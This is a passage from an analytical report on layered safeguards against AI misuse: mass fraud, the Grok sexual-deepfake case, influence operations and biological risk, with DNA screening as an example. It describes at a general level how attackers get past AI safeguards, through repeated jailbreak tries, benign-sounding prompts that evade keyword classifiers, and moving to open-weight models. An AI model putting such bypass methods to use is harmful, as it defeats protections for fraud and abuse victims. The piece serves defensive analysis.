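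Better filters could even increase the number of attempts that get through. If they drove another fifth of the fraudsters to open-weight models, the total would be 2,006, nearly twice as many as before. Some fraudsters would give up or make do with a weaker model instead, so the real effect might be much smaller. But experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops had already seen attackers move to open models as commercial chatbots became stricter.

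### Failures that overlap

The 1% figure also depends on the safeguards failing independently, so that an attempt that gets past the filters is no more likely than any other to get past the account checks. Suppose testers try the same 10,000 attempts on each safeguard separately. The filters miss 1,000, the account checks 2,000 and the messaging services 5,000. If the other two safeguards also miss all 1,000 attempts that the filters miss, 10% of attempts succeed and those two safeguards add nothing. If the three safeguards have no misses in common, no attempt succeeds. Testers can therefore learn little from separate success rates about how well the safeguards work in combination.

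Safeguards that rely on the same evidence tend to fail on the same cases. If a fraudulent payment request reads exactly like a real school's, neither the AI provider's filter nor the messaging service's spam filter can detect it from the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Using one company's model to check another's may therefore add less protection than it seems to. Safeguards that use different evidence should have fewer failures in common. Anthropic's probes and classifiers tended to make different mistakes, and a bank can notice a run of identical payments however the requests are worded.

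The same report compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections though none works perfectly. But attackers, unlike viruses, deliberately look for gaps. They also try again after failing and can tell others what worked. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers of safeguards.

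Skilled attackers reportedly succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025 when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success. A safeguard can therefore look strong when tested with single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

An account safeguard can make an unchanged filter more effective. If the provider closed the account after three tries, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 50% to about 19%, as long as they couldn't easily open another account.

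### What researchers have measured

Bengio and colleagues describe four layers: training, the safeguards on a finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect the layers together to protect much better than any single technique. However, most of the evidence they cite concerns one technique at a time, and they consider the overall effect on real harm uncertain. Researchers lack shared measures of how well safeguards work in practice and how this changes over time.

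Companies' own records don't fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Other studies found that even leading AI companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

The February 2026 edition of the report similarly found that developers were increasingly combining trained refusals with filters and monitors, but that a lack of incident reporting made it hard to tell how much these practices reduced risk. It also found little concrete evidence on how well society's defences, such as media literacy programmes, work against AI-related harm.

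The August 2026 review by GovAI also examines the evidence for each safeguard practice. It singles out tests before release because developers use the results both to set the conditions of release and to design the other safeguards. If a test misses a dangerous ability, that one error may lead the developer to leave several layers too weak.

Evidence about individual safeguards doesn't show how much their failures overlap. Measuring that would require following the same attempts through every layer. An AI provider knows which requests it refused, and a messaging service knows which messages its users reported, but neither can usually tell whether the same fraudster was behind both. The total number of attempts is also unknown. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, concludes that public reporting can't measure how common misuse of current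 models is.

In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call existing evaluations a "patchwork of evidence" that is hard to connect to real decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In their example, a hypothetical developer pays testers to attack the safeguards, estimates the effort needed to get past them, and uses that estimate in a model of how much the AI would help misusers.

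Measuring the effort needed to beat a safeguard, unlike counting blocked attempts, allows for people who keep trying. A safeguard that takes 200 hours to beat will put off most amateurs, whatever percentage of attempts it blocks in a test. But the developer still has to guess how many people would spend 200 hours, and how many would download another model instead.

### Grok's sexualised images

The school-trip fraud is hard to stop partly because the AI provider, the account operator and the messaging service each have only some of the information about it. The Grok case cannot be excused this way, because one group controlled the model, the accounts and the platform. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which since March 2025 has had the same owner as X Corp., the operator of the social media platform X.

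The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. People could use Grok through a standalone app or website, through a chatbot inside X, or by mentioning @Grok in a thread on X. Pictures from the app and chatbot were private unless the user shared them, but pictures that @Grok posted in a public thread were visible to everyone.

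@Grok became able to edit photographs in spring 2025, and in July a new model, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real women and children, often with innocent-sounding requests. The companies said they learned of this on 28 December. That day, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16.

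The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. News reports gave a lower estimate of 1.8 million. The commissioner took no position on the number. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI had no reliable way to count such images in the standalone app.

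The companies had safeguards before December. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people. Classifiers checked prompts and outputs, partly by looking for words such as "child", and the company used lists of hashes of known abuse images. People who hadn't logged in could make only a limited number of requests, which was meant to push misusers towards accounts that xAI could ban.

These measures were based on the mistaken assumption that misuse would be rare and easy to recognise. Innocent-sounding requests could get past a keyword search, and the resulting pictures were new, so they weren't on any hash list. The limit on anonymous users did little about the many users who were logged in. In its privacy assessment, xAI had considered sexual exploitation but not the possibility that many users would take part. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low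 risk.

xAI also made no separate assessment for @Grok, because @Grok used the same image generator and processed no new kinds of data. The commissioner replied that automatic publication in a thread created a different privacy risk. X Corp.'s assessment covered an older image model, and the company didn't update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026.

X also had no consent check. It knew which account had posted a photograph and which account was asking to change it, which is more than most AI providers know. It could have let users edit only pictures they had posted themselves, or asked the original poster for permission. Either check would have been imperfect, because people also post photographs of others, but it would have stopped strangers from using the button on someone's holiday pictures without permission.

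The table gives the changes in order. The measures in the last three rows come from the companies' reply to the commissioner's preliminary findings.

| Date | Change | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| From 28 December 2025 | The companies search for prohibited images and act against the users who made them | Distribution and account |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people on @Grok | Model |
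| 8 January | Only paying X subscribers can make images through @Grok | Account |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the chatbot inside X and the standalone app | Model |
| 16 and 22 January | X Corp. issues stricter guidelines on sexual content | Distribution |
| By June | xAI improves its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing | Model |
| By June | Users who don't pay lose image and video generation in the standalone app's Imagine tab, and get less of it in the chat | Account |
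| By June | The companies search for prohibited images without waiting for complaints | Distribution |

They began by cleaning up at the distribution stage while the generator kept making new images. xAI took more than ten days to introduce the block on @Grok and almost another week to extend it to the other two services. The commissioner found this response too slow. He also found that strong safeguards from the start could probably have prevented the harm at a comparable cost, while still giving users an image editor.

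X Corp. said its changes had reduced violations "by approximately half" but didn't give the original number. If the estimate of 3 million images in 11 days was right and the reduction applied to all of them, Grok would still have been making about 136,000 a day.

Figures from AI Forensics, another non-profit organisation, suggest a larger improvement. More than half of the images it sampled around the end of December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with close to 10% on 13 and 14 January. However, its measure included lawful pictures, and a smaller share doesn't show how many harmful images remained. In its updated privacy assessment, X Corp. presented the episode as evidence that its incident response was effective, but the commissioner disagreed.

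Canada's commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January and reported on 11 June. The companies argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He found that the companies had used people's personal information without valid consent and for a purpose a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

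He recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to yearly independent audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. The complaint was still unresolved when the findings appeared, because the companies had described their new safeguards but had not shown that they worked. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for a modernised privacy law with fines and the power to order companies to comply.

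Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had stronger powers. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The investigation began in January, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

Common ownership made safeguards easier to coordinate, but it also removed an outside check, since X's moderators were not judging another firm's product. Adding one button connected an image editor to millions of accounts and a public audience before anyone had properly assessed the combination.

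### Four misuses compared

For Grok, the model was the most useful layer to act on, because removing posts couldn't keep up with an image editor open to so many people. For other misuses, the most useful layer may be different, depending on how many outputs the misuser needs, who notices the harm and whether anyone can undo it. The table gives the typical case.

| Misuse | Outputs needed | Who notices the harm | Can anyone undo it? | Where most of the load falls |
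|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | One | The victim, often after others have seen the image | Platforms can remove copies, but people have already seen them | Model, including its training data |
| Mass fraud | One message sent many times, or many variations | Victims, often after paying | Banks can sometimes stop or return a payment | Distribution, along with banks |
| Influence operations | Many posts, or a few articles in trusted outlets | Often nobody, because there is no single victim | Partly, since corrections don't reach everyone | Distribution, including editors |
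| Help with biological weapons | A few correct answers | Perhaps nobody until people fall ill | No | Model, together with controls on materials |

A single sexual deepfake is enough to cause harm, so rate limits hardly help, and removal usually comes after someone has seen the image. The model is the best place to act because a hosted provider can refuse to generate any such images with little effect on other users. The EU's ban on nudification apps adds pressure to act there.

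With open-weight models, preventing misuse depends more on safeguards in training data, hosting sites and platforms. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

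Developers have less incentive to prevent AI-generated intimate images than the harm justifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses these images as an example of a market failure, because victims suffer harm that the company doesn't. It also notes that leading developers give less attention to intimate images than to weapons and cyberattacks in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks.

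Filters often can't distinguish the messages used in mass fraud from honest ones, but the fraudster has to contact many people and collect their money, and both steps leave evidence. The first parent to report a fraudulent school-trip message can protect the others if the messaging service suspends the sender's number and the bank freezes the account used to collect the money.

A criminal defrauding a single company may need only one convincing document or video call. Wu and colleagues describe an accounting team that accepts a fabricated screenshot as proof of payment. The team can avoid the loss by checking its own transaction records. The researchers recommend confirming requests through a separate channel when the decision is important, which works even if nobody can tell that the image is fake.

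An AI provider can't refuse to write most of the posts in an influence operation without also refusing ordinary political writing. But platforms can see which accounts act together, and editors can check who is offering them an article.

AI providers still have an important supporting role. The internal reports that the Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT, for example, gave OpenAI evidence that no platform had. That evidence is most useful if the company shares it, because closing a ChatGPT account doesn't remove an article from a news site. The harm from an influence operation builds up more slowly than the harm from a fraud or an attack, so an investigation that takes weeks can still limit it. Measuring the benefit is much harder, since nobody can easily count the people who would otherwise have changed their minds.

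A few correct answers might be enough to help someone building a biological weapon past an obstacle, and nobody can take the information back, so even a very low failure rate can be too high. If each serious attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This risk justifies filtering, refusals, classifiers and identity checks that would be too strict for email or office work.

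In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Specialised biological AI tools also pose a risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools was both. These tools probably offer less to an amateur than a chatbot that explains each step, but they give people another way around the safeguards on hosted models.

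### Screening DNA orders

Controls on materials include screening DNA orders. A DNA company can compare the sequence a customer orders with sequences from dangerous organisms before making it. The company can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

This check is better targeted than a chatbot filter. The company sees exactly what the customer wants to make, whereas a chatbot may receive only a general question about biology. The check also affects fewer people, since millions of students ask about viruses but very few order viral DNA. A vaccine laboratory can show its credentials and receive its order.

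The failures of DNA order screening should overlap less with those of AI safeguards, because a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to answer doesn't change the sequence on an order form. If a chatbot's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts and DNA screening independently stopped 80%, only 2% would get past both. But screening protects only against attacks that need ordered DNA, and only if the companies that could supply it take part. If half of the attackers could avoid screening, 6% of attempts would get through.

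Other defences therefore have to work after an attack has begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists networks that detect outbreaks early, contact tracing, quarantine, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. The Frontier Model Forum considers society-wide measures an important complement to the safeguards AI developers can build. These defences would also help against natural epidemics, so they can be worth their cost even if nobody uses AI to make a weapon.

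However, the report's examples predate AI, and it cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also found that known spending on society's defences against AI risks was small compared with investment in AI. The benefits of these defences are spread over everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them.
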